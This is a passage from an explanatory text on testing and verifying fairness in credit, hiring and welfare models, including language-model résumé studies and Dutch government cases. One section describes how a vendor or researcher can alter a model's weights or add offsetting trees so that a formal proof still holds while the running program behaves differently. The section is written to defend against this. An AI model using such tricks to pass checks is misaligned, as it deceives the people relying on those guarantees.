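All the tools could run on ten classifiers across the two data sets. On eight of these, one of the two versions of MLCheck found the most failures. SG found more on the random forest above and on the Adult decision tree, although the difference on the decision tree was small compared with the variation between runs.

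The last two rows matter more than the ranking because MLCheck's results there depended on the type of model it used as the imitation. On the first fairness-aware classifier, it found failures only with a neural network. On the second, it found none with a neural network and an average of 121 with a decision tree. A lender that had used only one type of imitation could have concluded that a discriminating model was fair.

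Requirements with narrow conditions are especially difficult for random testing. Another experiment used a requirement of the same form as requirement A: if certain pixels of an image have certain colours, a network that reads handwritten digits must give a particular answer. Hypothesis, a general-purpose random testing tool, typically stopped after about 40 minutes because it couldn't generate images that met the condition. MLCheck found a counterexample in every run with a network imitation. With a tree imitation, it found none in the hardest cases, where the researchers had added 10,000 doctored images to the training data to make violations rare.

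### From random tests to directed searches

The first widely used tool for this kind of test was Themis, which Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) presented in *Fairness Testing*. Themis draws random inputs, changes the protected feature in each, and counts how often the output changes. It stops when its estimate of that share is precise enough. The researchers applied it to 20 programs, 12 of which came from research on avoiding discrimination. One, a decision tree designed not to discriminate by sex, gave men and women positive predictions at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart, but changing a person's sex changed the prediction for 11.27% of inputs. Group rates can stay close despite such changes when some favour men and others favour women.

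Themis can also search for every combination of features that affects more than a chosen share of decisions. If changing race alone changes the decision for 75% of inputs, allowing changes to race, sex or both affects at least as many, so Themis doesn't test the larger combination. With this shortcut, the search took between 72 and about 325,000 tests per program, at 99% confidence and a margin of error of five percentage points.

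Random tests rarely hit a small region of failing inputs, so *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) introduced Aequitas, which searches in two stages. It first draws random inputs until some fail, then makes small changes to their unprotected features, because nearby inputs often fail too. In the loan model, it might start with an applicant who has an income of 40 and no defaults. Raising or lowering the income by 1 gives another failure, but adding a default doesn't. The most advanced version of Aequitas learns from these results to change income more often.

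Udeshi and colleagues tested six classifiers that predict income from US census data, with sex as the protected attribute. These are four of their results for the most advanced version:

| Classifier | Failures among random inputs | Inputs Aequitas generated | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine trained for fairness | 3.5% | 357,375 | 70.3% |
| Random forest | 8.3% | 282,973 | 35.0% |
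| Decision tree | 0.5% | 248,229 | 6.7% |
| Ordinary support vector machine | 0.2% | 100,101 | 1.2% |

The last column measures how well the search works, not how often the model discriminates. The first classifier's figure is 70.3%, but a separate estimate from random sampling put the failing share of the input space at 3.9%. Quoting 70.3% as the failure rate would overstate it about eighteenfold.

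Later tools mostly differ in how they guide the search. SG, described in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018), approximates the model's behaviour around particular inputs with a decision tree, then uses a solver to find inputs that follow other paths through the tree. Over 12 benchmarks, it generated 3.72 times as many failing tests as Themis, whose count included duplicates. MLCheck extends this approach by approximating the whole model.

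ADF, the tool in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021), follows a network's gradient, which shows how the output responds to a small change in each input. Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, but *MAFT* (2024) presents a black-box method that estimates it from outputs alone. The method needs the model's score, not just its yes-or-no decision, because a small change to an input rarely changes the decision.

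Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, add a causal step to existing searches. They estimate which unprotected feature the protected one influences most, and keep that feature out of the random changes. Across 1,296 combinations of data set, model, search tool and measure, this improved the results in 93% of cases and found up to 420 more failures, with at most about 270 seconds of extra computing. But their definition of a failure also includes pairs of people who differ in that second feature as well as the protected one. If the feature were income, it would include a pair with one applicant in group 0 with an income of 50 and another in group 1 with an income of 70, which requirement B doesn't cover. Some of the additional failures may therefore come from the broader definition.

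### Discrimination clusters

Most of these tools count failing pairs. HyFair, the tool in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (December 2025), instead searches for the people whose scores vary most. It divides a network's scores into bands of five percentage points. It then runs the network for each person with different combinations of protected attributes, such as race, sex and age, and counts how many bands the scores fall into.

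HyFair first uses a solver to look for one pair of people with clearly different scores. This stage uses the network's weights, so HyFair is only partly a black-box method. It then searches from that pair by simulated annealing, which usually moves to inputs with more distinct scores but sometimes accepts worse ones to avoid getting stuck.

The researchers ran this search on 18 networks for four hours at a time and averaged ten runs. On one Adult network, it tried about 2,600 inputs per run and found failures on 2,245 of them. The worst inputs, only about four per run, had scores in 19 different bands. Retraining the network on the failures reduced their number to 1,244 but raised the worst case to 20 bands, an increase that a developer who only counted failures would have missed.

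These failures concern scores, so they don't always violate requirement B. A bank that approves everyone with a score above 50% would make the same decision about a person whose score ranges from 55% to 95%.

The experiments also show why testing is useful even after a proof. The paper reports that HyFair certified two other networks as free of such failures, but its own comparison lists failures that Fairify found in both. If the two tools used the same networks and definition, the certificates are wrong. Running each network on Fairify's pairs would show in seconds whether they are.

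### False alarms

A tool that runs the real model on every pair of inputs it reports can't produce a false alarm about the requirement as written. Udeshi and colleagues claim this for Aequitas, and Sharma and colleagues claim it for MLCheck. A pair may still be a false alarm in another sense if it describes people who couldn't exist.

In the Adult data, for example, the "relationship" feature can have the value "husband" or "wife". Changing only a married man's sex produces a female husband. *FairLay-ML* (2024) reports how often this kind of test gives the wrong result. The researchers examined 100 randomly chosen test cases by hand and adjusted related features where necessary. Changing only the protected attribute flagged 20.4% of the cases that were not discriminatory after correction (false positives) and missed 27.5% of those that were (false negatives). A false negative occurs if the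 model treats a husband and a female husband alike but treats a wife differently.

These rates are rough because they come from only 100 cases in one study. To keep the inputs consistent, a test can change the related features along with sex, as *Fairness Invariants* (2026) does. This tests a different requirement, however, and somebody has to decide which features depend on sex. Changing "husband" to "wife" is uncontroversial, but changing occupation or income would need a causal model.

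### What passing a test shows

One confirmed failure shows that a model violates a requirement. A search that finds no failures proves that the model meets the requirement only if the search covers every input. Testing every pair is feasible for the loan model with incomes in whole thousands, because its 2,412 inputs form only 1,206 pairs for requirement B. The data sets that Du and Chen used allow between 9.2 million and about four quadrillion inputs, so a million tests on the largest would cover less than a billionth of the possible inputs.

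When no test fails, the conclusions a tester can draw about the untested inputs depend on how they chose the tested ones. If they chose n inputs at random, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. Themis's formula for the margin of error, z√(p(1 − p)/n), doesn't work here because the estimated failure rate p is 0, which makes the margin 0 however small the sample.

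The rule of three doesn't apply to a directed search either, because its inputs are not a random sample. Aequitas could generate 300,000 inputs near one another and leave most of the input space untested. Only its random first stage supports a statistical claim. Udeshi and colleagues argue that this stage almost certainly finds a failure if one exists, using the example of a model that fails on 1% of inputs. A thousand random inputs would have only a 0.004% chance of missing every failure in that model. If the model failed on one input in a million, that chance would be 99.9%.

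A lender should therefore use both methods. A directed search is better for finding failures before the model goes into use, and a separate random sample can then put an upper bound on how common the remaining failures are. The lender can check the search itself by planting an error in a copy of the model, as with a solver, and seeing whether the search finds it.

### Paired prompts for language models

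Some employers and lenders may want a language model to read applications or advise on them. The model's input is then text, called a prompt, and the condition of a requirement has to refer to what the text states. A tester usually starts with a template that has gaps for the relevant facts:

```
Applicant: {name}
Annual income: {income} thousand
Past defaults: {defaults}
Should the bank approve this loan? Answer yes or no.
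```

For requirement B, the tester enters the same income and number of defaults twice, first with a name common in one group and then with a name common in another. The two answers must match. For requirement A, the tester enters incomes of at least 60, no defaults and various names, and the answer must always be yes. To test monotonicity, the tester raises only the stated income, and the answer must never change from yes to no.

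The choice of names affects the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex, selected with the help of US voter registration and mortgage records. Surnames come from census data, and men and women of the same race get the same surname. Checking requirement A completely for the template above would take 45,120 prompts, one for each combination of these 320 names and the 141 incomes from 60 to 200 thousand in steps of one thousand.

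That check would be complete for only one template. An applicant could also write "I earn 5,000 a month", "my salary went up to 62 last spring" or "I have never missed a payment", and could add a letter that explains an old debt. There is no complete list of texts that state an income of at least 60. Two careful readers may even disagree about whether a text meets the condition, for example if the applicant's wages are 45 and rent from a lodger makes up the rest. A program can check the condition in a table of features by comparing two numbers, but someone has to interpret free text first.

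Within a single template, the gaps behave like ordinary features, so a tester could use a directed search to fill them. But Aequitas's hundreds of thousands of runs would be slow and expensive on a large language model, and MLCheck only supports requirements on models without randomness. Language models often sample their words at random, so a tester has to turn the randomness off or ask each question several times.

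### Studies of résumé screening

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of about 6,000 real US job advertisements, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model received one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a first interview.

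GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for white names than for Black names. Later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but a single 2023 model is weak evidence of how that generation behaved.

The average gap is also a poor guide to whether the pair requirement holds. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers within 1,396 pairs (5.8%), and Llama-3.1-8B did so within 3,643 (15.2%). Gemma-4-31B had the fewest such pairs among the later models, with 547. GPT-5.4-mini's gap of 0.14 points was not significant and amounts to a difference of only about 34 pairs. But this model also gave different answers within at least 547 pairs, so at least 250 pairs must have favoured each side. All 14 models therefore violate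 the requirement that changing the name leave the decision the same.

Some of these failures may not be due to race. A model might also give different answers for two white names, or for the same application submitted twice, since hosted models don't always give the same answer to the same input even with randomness turned off. A tester can measure both effects by adding such pairs as controls. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used another control, a résumé without a name. Compared with that résumé, one model rated an underqualified candidate lower when a name was included, whether male or female, and another model rated a well-qualified candidate higher.

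Other studies reach different conclusions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study with 750,000 prompts in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white female-sounding names. It also describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the names in applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. Whether the model rated applicants or ranked them affected the results about as much as the names did.

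Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which covers the same three areas, calculates how likely its tests were to detect an effect. With 12 sets of matched job applicants and two runs of each, the tests would detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations 77% of the time and a difference of 0.5 standard deviations 33% of the time. For loans and medical care, with three runs each, the figures were 92% and 48%. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points is about 0.09 times the standard deviation of the differences between paired answers. A study with a few dozen sets would probably miss a gap that small, even though the gap could affect thousands of people if many employers used the model.

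Test results can also depend on the cue used to indicate a person's group. Tonneau and colleagues, whose work the pain-management paper summarises, compared different cues for the same group over 14.8 million prompts. The cues changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways, and the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. A model that passes a test with names could therefore fail if the application mentions a church or a sports club.

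### Statistical guarantees for language models

The power calculation in *AgentFairBench* shows which effects a null result can rule out, but it doesn't give an upper limit on how often a model violates a requirement. A tester can get such a limit by sampling prompts from a defined distribution. Suppose a lender draws 3,000 random combinations of income, defaults and paired names for the template above, and the model gives matching answers every time. By the rule of three, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such pairs get different answers.

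The guarantee covers only prompts drawn in the same way. It would not cover applications written in the applicants' own words, or the same template with a request for a rating instead of a yes or no. A lender can broaden the distribution by sampling from real letters and changing only the name, but each letter should then count only once. Gao and colleagues faced a similar problem because four pairs shared each job advertisement, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole advertisements instead of pairs.

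If a vendor updates a hosted language model, the lender has to draw a new sample and repeat the test. A failing pair from the old version is still worth keeping, because checking it on the new version takes only two prompts.

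## From the checked model to decisions about real people

A solver proves a requirement about a function that turns a list of numbers into a decision. An applicant goes through a longer process, with a form, other programs and staff before and after that function. The proof of requirement A shows that the loan model approves every record with an income of at least 60 and no defaults. Whether the lender approves every such person depends on the rest of the process.

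### One application from form to decision

Suppose an applicant in group 0 has never defaulted and earns 4,700 every four weeks. Thirteen payments come to 61,100 a year, so she meets A's condition. But the lender's form has a field for "income per pay period", and the program that prepares the data uses twelve periods a year. It multiplies 4,700 by 12, divides by 1,000 and gives the model an income of 56.4. The model computes a sum of −0.5 and declines her application.

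The proof of A is still correct, because the record the model received doesn't meet A's condition. An applicant in group 1 with the same pay and no defaults would get a sum of 1 and be approved, so in this case the faulty program harms only group 0. A clerk's typing error, or a credit bureau that confuses two people with the same name, could have a similar effect.

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term embedding gap for the difference between a model's input numbers and the things those numbers stand for. They write the full calculation as u(f(e(x))), where e turns facts about a person into numbers, f is the model, and u turns its output into a decision. A proof about the whole system then has three steps:

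1. The model f meets a requirement on numbers.
2. Any model that meets it, combined with e and u, also meets the requirement as stated in real-world terms.
3. Any program that uses this combination does what the lender promised.

A solver handles step 1. In the example, step 2 fails because e produces 56.4 for somebody who earns 61,100. The solver's output doesn't show this error because the query doesn't include e. A lender that wants the guarantee to cover people has to write e down and check it too. If e is just a few unit conversions, this is ordinary software testing.

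Features that come from staff instead of a calculation are a particular problem for pair requirements. Suppose caseworkers rate each applicant's attitude and tend to rate group 0 lower. Two people who differ only in group can then have records that also differ in the attitude rating. The model can satisfy requirement B on all records while the process treats the two people differently.

The embedding gap can also produce false counterexamples. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no feature should only be 0 or 1, but that treating the two values as separate cases slows solvers down. People therefore often let the feature take any value from 0 to 1, so a solver can return a counterexample with a value such as 0.97, which no real person could have.

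### Thresholds, retraining and overrides

Lenders adjust their thresholds more often than they retrain their models, and a small adjustment can change which requirements hold:

| Approve if the sum is above | Applicants approved | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no defaults, and either income of at least 60 or group 1 | holds | fails |
| 1 | no defaults and income of at least 60 | holds | holds |
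| 2.5 | no defaults, income of at least 60 and group 1 | fails | fails |

Proofs about the score still hold when the threshold changes. If the score never falls as income rises, a higher income can't turn an approval into a refusal at any threshold. Two people with identical scores also get the same decision, whatever the threshold.

Some systems have no fixed threshold. Between 2017 and 2021, the city of Rotterdam ranked its welfare recipients by a risk score and referred the top 10% for investigation. Whether the city investigated a person therefore also depended on everyone else's scores. In such a system, a requirement like A can't be written as a condition on one person's record, but requirements on the score still can. Rotterdam also retrained its model every year, so any proof would have had to be repeated each time.

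If loan officers can overturn any of the model's decisions, no guarantee about those decisions carries over to the lender's. If officers can only turn refusals into approvals, A carries over, because every approval by the model stands. The guarantee that nobody with a default gets a loan doesn't carry over, because an officer could approve an applicant the model refused for a default. B doesn't carry over either, even if the model satisfies it, since officers may make more exceptions for one group than for the other.

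### The program that runs

Cordeiro and colleagues use a second term, implementation gap, for the difference between the model a solver analyses and the program that makes decisions. Developers usually convert a network to the ONNX format before checking it, and do much of the conversion by hand. An ONNX file also does not specify the order in which a program does additions. The file's meaning can depend on the version of the format, so Roy and colleagues emphasise the need to record the version with every check, a step people sometimes omit.

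Such details matter because rounding can change a decision. In the earlier example of three trees that give 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3 points, the exact sum is 0, which means a refusal. Double precision (64-bit arithmetic) gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the program approves, but 32-bit arithmetic gives exactly 0, so it refuses.

The order in which a program adds the points can also change the decision. Adding 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 points from left to right in double precision gives about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, which means approval, but adding the two negative numbers first gives exactly 0, which means refusal. A program that splits its additions among many processors may not always use the same order, so the same applicant could get different decisions on different days.

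In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the models, records and thresholds fixed, changed only how computers carried out the calculations, and measured how often decisions changed. Their four data sets covered income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions. One model, a language model with four billion weights, read each record as text and chose between two answers. Switching from 64-bit to standard 32-bit arithmetic changed none of the language model's 204,204 decisions. TF32, a faster mode that rounds numbers more coarsely before multiplying them, changed 41 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another. Only about 38% of the people affected on either processor were affected on both.

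Coarser formats had larger effects. A language model with 24 billion weights predicted that 45% of people in the employment data had a job when it ran in standard 32-bit arithmetic, and 54% when it ran in FP8, an 8-bit format that makes models cheaper to run. So at least about 1,800 of the 20,000 predictions changed. The gap between men's and women's rates fell from 5.67 to 4.17 percentage points, so the model passed a test with a 5-point limit that it had failed in 32-bit arithmetic. Zhang and Chu don't conclude that FP8 is fairer. Sampling error alone had already made this verdict uncertain, along with every other pass-or-fail verdict that changed at the original thresholds.

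FP8 also rounds the model's weights, so the lender would be using a different function from the one the solver checked. If a vendor proves a requirement for the full-precision model and then runs an 8-bit version, the proof doesn't cover the version in use.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

Zhang and Chu note that a calculation error can change a decision only if the score is no farther from the threshold than the size of the error. A lender can use this to make sure that a proof about the model also holds for the running program. It does if a solver shows that every applicant who meets a condition scores more than 0.01 above the threshold, and the program is never off by more than 0.01. Requirement A has a wide margin, because the lowest sum it covers is 2.5. The rule that nobody with a default gets a loan has no margin, because some of these applicants have a sum of exactly 0. This rule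 holds for the program only because computers store 2 and −2 exactly.

Someone still has to establish how large the error can be. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that broke robustness guarantees from two checkers that ignored rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether a more cautious check has the same weakness. This check uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. If the winning class leads by more than this constant times some distance, no input within that distance can change the class. The constant usually overstates the network's sensitivity, so one might expect the excess to absorb rounding errors.

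A guarantee proved for the checked model doesn't always hold for the network that runs. Murray found false guarantees for all three ordinary image classifiers tested, but only for changes to the input of about two millionths or less. For the larger changes people normally check, a search of the test images found none. Murray then altered the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits, so that it added a million partway through and subtracted the effect before the output. Accuracy stayed at 98.3%, and the checker, which assumes exact arithmetic, still guaranteed 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the running network classified differently.

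The loan model can show a cruder form of the trick. Suppose a vendor adds a tree at the start that gives everybody 10¹⁷ points and a tree at the end that subtracts them. The exact sums stay the same, so a solver would still prove A. But in double precision, numbers near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart, so rounding erases the points from trees 1 and 2. Every sum is 0, and the program declines everybody. A lender that buys a model with its proof should therefore also run the model.

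Murray's own method adds a limit on the rounding error to the check, and a proof in the proof assistant Rocq shows that the result is sound for the running network. The method takes milliseconds per record and handled a table of 500,000 test records. On most of the networks, it gave almost as many guarantees as a check that ignores rounding. The program that carries out the method is separate from the proof and has not itself been proved correct. The guarantees also cover only small changes around individual records, so they would not establish requirement B for everyone.

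Another approach is to check the program's source code with general software verifiers, which already take rounding into account. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight of these tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code for which the right answer was known. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the pieces, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time.

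One of the examples is a monotonicity requirement. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(1 + |x|), called SoftSign, never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 when x is 0.000003 higher. A credit model that ended in this function could therefore give somebody a lower score for a slightly higher income. The drop matters only if the score is right at the threshold, but a proof in exact arithmetic would wrongly rule it out.

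Tree ensembles are easier to check because they only compare and add numbers. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's tool already copies the arithmetic of the software that runs its trees. This is a practical reason to prefer trees for a credit model.

### Correcting outputs as they appear

A lender can also enforce some requirements while the system runs. In *Generalization Analysis on Learning with a Concurrent Verifier* (2022), Nishino, Nakamura and Yasuda study a module that receives each input together with the model's output. If the two satisfy the requirement, the module passes the output on. Otherwise it replaces the output with one that satisfies it. For requirement A, the module needs one line of code that approves any applicant whose income is at least 60 and who has no defaults.

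Because the guard acts on the final output, the guarantee needs no proof about the model and still holds after retraining, a change of threshold, or rounding inside the model. The guard does not help the applicant whose income reached the model as 56.4, since it reads the same record. It also has to be the last step, or a later override could undo its effect.

A guard can make the model less accurate by overruling a correct output. It overrules only outputs that break the requirement, so this happens only when the correct answer breaks the requirement too. For example, if 1% of all applicants have a high income and no defaults but won't repay, the guard for A raises the error rate by at most one percentage point.

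Nishino and colleagues prove that adding the guard after training works well if the type of model can, in principle, get every case right. A well-trained model with a guard is then nearly as accurate as the best guarded model of that type. Hardly any lender could make this assumption, and without it the lender may choose the wrong model. Suppose one model misjudges 10% of applicants and another misjudges 12%, so the lender picks the first. If all of the second model's errors break requirement A and none of the first model's do, the guard would correct every error of the second and none of the first, so the second would have been the better choice.

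Lenders should therefore compare models with the guard switched on. They can also include the guard in training. Nishino and colleagues prove that this does not worsen a standard upper limit on the error for new cases, but finding the best model may take more computation.

The method assumes that every input has at least one permitted output. If one rule requires approving an applicant and another requires refusing them, a guard can't satisfy both. The method also can't enforce equal approval rates, because no single decision violates that requirement.

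### Approving if either group would be approved

Requirement B compares two people, but a guard can still enforce it by running the model twice for each applicant, once with the group set to 0 and once with it set to 1. The guard approves the applicant if at least one run results in approval.

To see that this works, take two applicants who differ only in group. The guard runs the model on the same two records for both of them, so it gets the same two answers and makes the same decision. ∎

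The argument works for any model that always gives the same output for the same record. The lender doesn't need to know which group the applicant belongs to. Requirement A still holds, because the guard never turns an approval into a refusal. The rule that nobody with a default gets a loan also holds, because both runs end in refusal for such a person.

The guard approves more applicants than the model alone. In the loan model, the two runs disagree about everyone with no defaults and an income below 60, and the guard approves them all. Suppose, as before, that 40% of applicants earn below 60, that 70% have no defaults independently of income, and that the two groups are equally large at every combination of income and default history. The approval rate rises from 56% to 70%. The extra 14% are people in group 0 whom the model would have declined, and if many of them don't repay, the lender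 loses money. Approving only if both runs approve also satisfies B, but it cuts the approval rate to 42% and declines people in group 1 whom the model would have approved.

The rule becomes more lenient as more protected attributes are included. With two sexes and five racial categories, the model must be run ten times, and one approval is enough. Some runs may use records that make little sense, such as a female husband. The rule also does not change proxies such as postcodes.

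The same idea fails for similar people. Suppose a lender approves incomes of at least 60 and wants to treat people alike if their incomes differ by at most 1. It could approve anyone within 1 of an approved income, but that only moves the boundary to 59, where applicants with 58.9 and 59 get different decisions. Applying the rule again moves the boundary to 58, and so on until the lender approves everybody. This happens because similarity links all applicants in a chain. "Identical except for group" instead sorts them into separate pairs, so a decision about one pair doesn't affect any other.

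As a partial solution, Nishino and colleagues suggest fixing a list of sample inputs and requiring any input close to a sample to get the same output as that sample. This protects people near the samples. But if the lender declines a sample applicant with an income of 59 and approves one with an income of 60, no decision about an income of 59.5 agrees with both.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

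Outsiders rarely get to run a model that a government uses on its residents. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the model that Rotterdam used to score its 30,000 welfare recipients for risk of fraud. The model is a boosted ensemble of 500 trees with 315 input features. The city investigated an average of about 1,000 people a year because of their scores, sometimes with home visits. It refused to release the training data but accidentally included it in the code of a web page it sent the reporters. The reporters used these records, without names or postcodes, for their tests.

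In one test, the reporters made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and to female in the other, and ran the model on both. This tests requirement B for gender. People were 1.25 times as likely to be put in the high-risk group when their gender was set to female, so changing gender alone must have changed the flag for some people, each of whom is a counterexample to the requirement.

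The test also showed a larger effect of gender than a comparison of averages would have. Women's real scores were on average only 0.01 higher than men's, but changing gender alone raised a score by almost 0.02. Other differences between the men and women in the data had offset about half of the effect.

Anyone could have written this requirement in 2017, and testing it takes two runs per record. The city could also have required that a recipient's command of Dutch not affect the score. About 20 features concern language, so the test has to change them together. When the reporters did this, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selection by language as indirect discrimination by origin. A third requirement could have concerned missing or unclear data. Many records had a language code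 of 0, which the city could not explain, and people with this code were overrepresented in the high-risk group.

None of these requirements would have revealed that the model was poor at its job or that its training data included too few young people. By the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. The training data included 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880, although age affected the score more than any other feature. Some features recorded caseworkers' opinions, including comments on people's appearance, and a requirement on the model can't make those opinions fair.

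Rotterdam had written code to test whether certain groups were overrepresented among high scores, but it told the reporters it had not used it. The city says it later found bias through similar checks, failed to remove the bias and suspended the model in 2021. The Municipality of Rotterdam's *Reexamining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, gives February 2022 as the end date.

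### Two systems that never saw the protected attribute

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city spent hundreds of thousands of euros, hired consultants, audited its model for bias and asked welfare recipients for advice. The model scored new welfare applications on 15 features and sent those that scored above 0.56 to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. None of the features named gender or ethnic background, so Requirement B held for both from the start and could have been proved in one line.

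Yet when the city tested the model on past applications, it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, according to Lighthouse Reports. To correct this, the city gave different weights to its training examples, and most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities disappeared on the same applications. From June to August 2023, the city used the new model on all incoming applications. It wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations without finding a noticeably larger share of faulty applications. The city shelved the model that November.

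Checking if-then requirements on single records or pairs could not have revealed this reversal. The city wanted the same share of people to be wrongly flagged in each group. That share depends on who applies and which applications contain errors, so a result from one set of applicants did not carry over to the next. At most, the city could have required that particular features not affect the score, if it had known in advance which ones acted as proxies.

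The Dutch student-grant agency DUO used a much simpler system from 2012 to 2023 to check for improper grants. A fixed rule gave students higher risk scores if they were in vocational education, were young or lived near their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this led to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background. The problem went unnoticed for over ten years and affected more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the responsible minister apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

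Anyone who read DUO's rule could have confirmed that it treated students with the same education, age and distance from their parents alike. The harm came entirely from features that acted as proxies for migration background. A stricter requirement could have demanded the same score for students who differ in education and distance, but that would have left age as the rule's only input. Finding out that education and distance disadvantaged one group also had to come first, and it took data on migration background, which the national statistics office supplied as totals.

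Such data are often unavailable, so Holstege and colleagues also tested a method that works without them. It sorts students into clusters and looks for one with an unusually high rate of high-risk scores. The cluster it found contained many vocational students who lived near their parents, which matched the groups found using the official figures. A tool like this can help people choose which features to name in a requirement, but it can't show whether using those features is lawful, because European law permits indirect discrimination if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

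### Legal duties to test

Laws that require testing mostly concern selection rates rather than individual decisions. Since July 2023, New York City has prohibited employers from screening people with automated tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias. These audits report the share of candidates selected from each group and the ratios between those shares. A tool can pass with equal rates even if changing a candidate's sex would often change the decision. An employer that has proved that its tool meets requirement B still needs the audit.

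Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, high-risk systems include many of those used for credit, hiring and welfare. Providers must define metrics and probability thresholds in advance and test these systems against them before release. A provider could choose the share of applicants for whom requirement B fails as one of these metrics, but the act doesn't require it. In 2025, Holstege and colleagues described the duties for high-risk systems as mostly self-regulatory and not yet put into practice. In American lending, Regulation B requires a scoring system that uses age to be statistically sound, which also concerns how well the system predicts repayment overall.

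Privacy law makes some of this testing difficult. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion and health, and without such data testers cannot directly compare error rates between groups. The AI Act allows an exception where using the data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues consider it legally uncertain how the two laws interact. Requirement B can be tested without data on people's real groups if the protected attribute is one of the model's inputs, because a tester can set it to each value in turn. For models like Amsterdam's and DUO's, which never receive the attribute, the tester needs the data.
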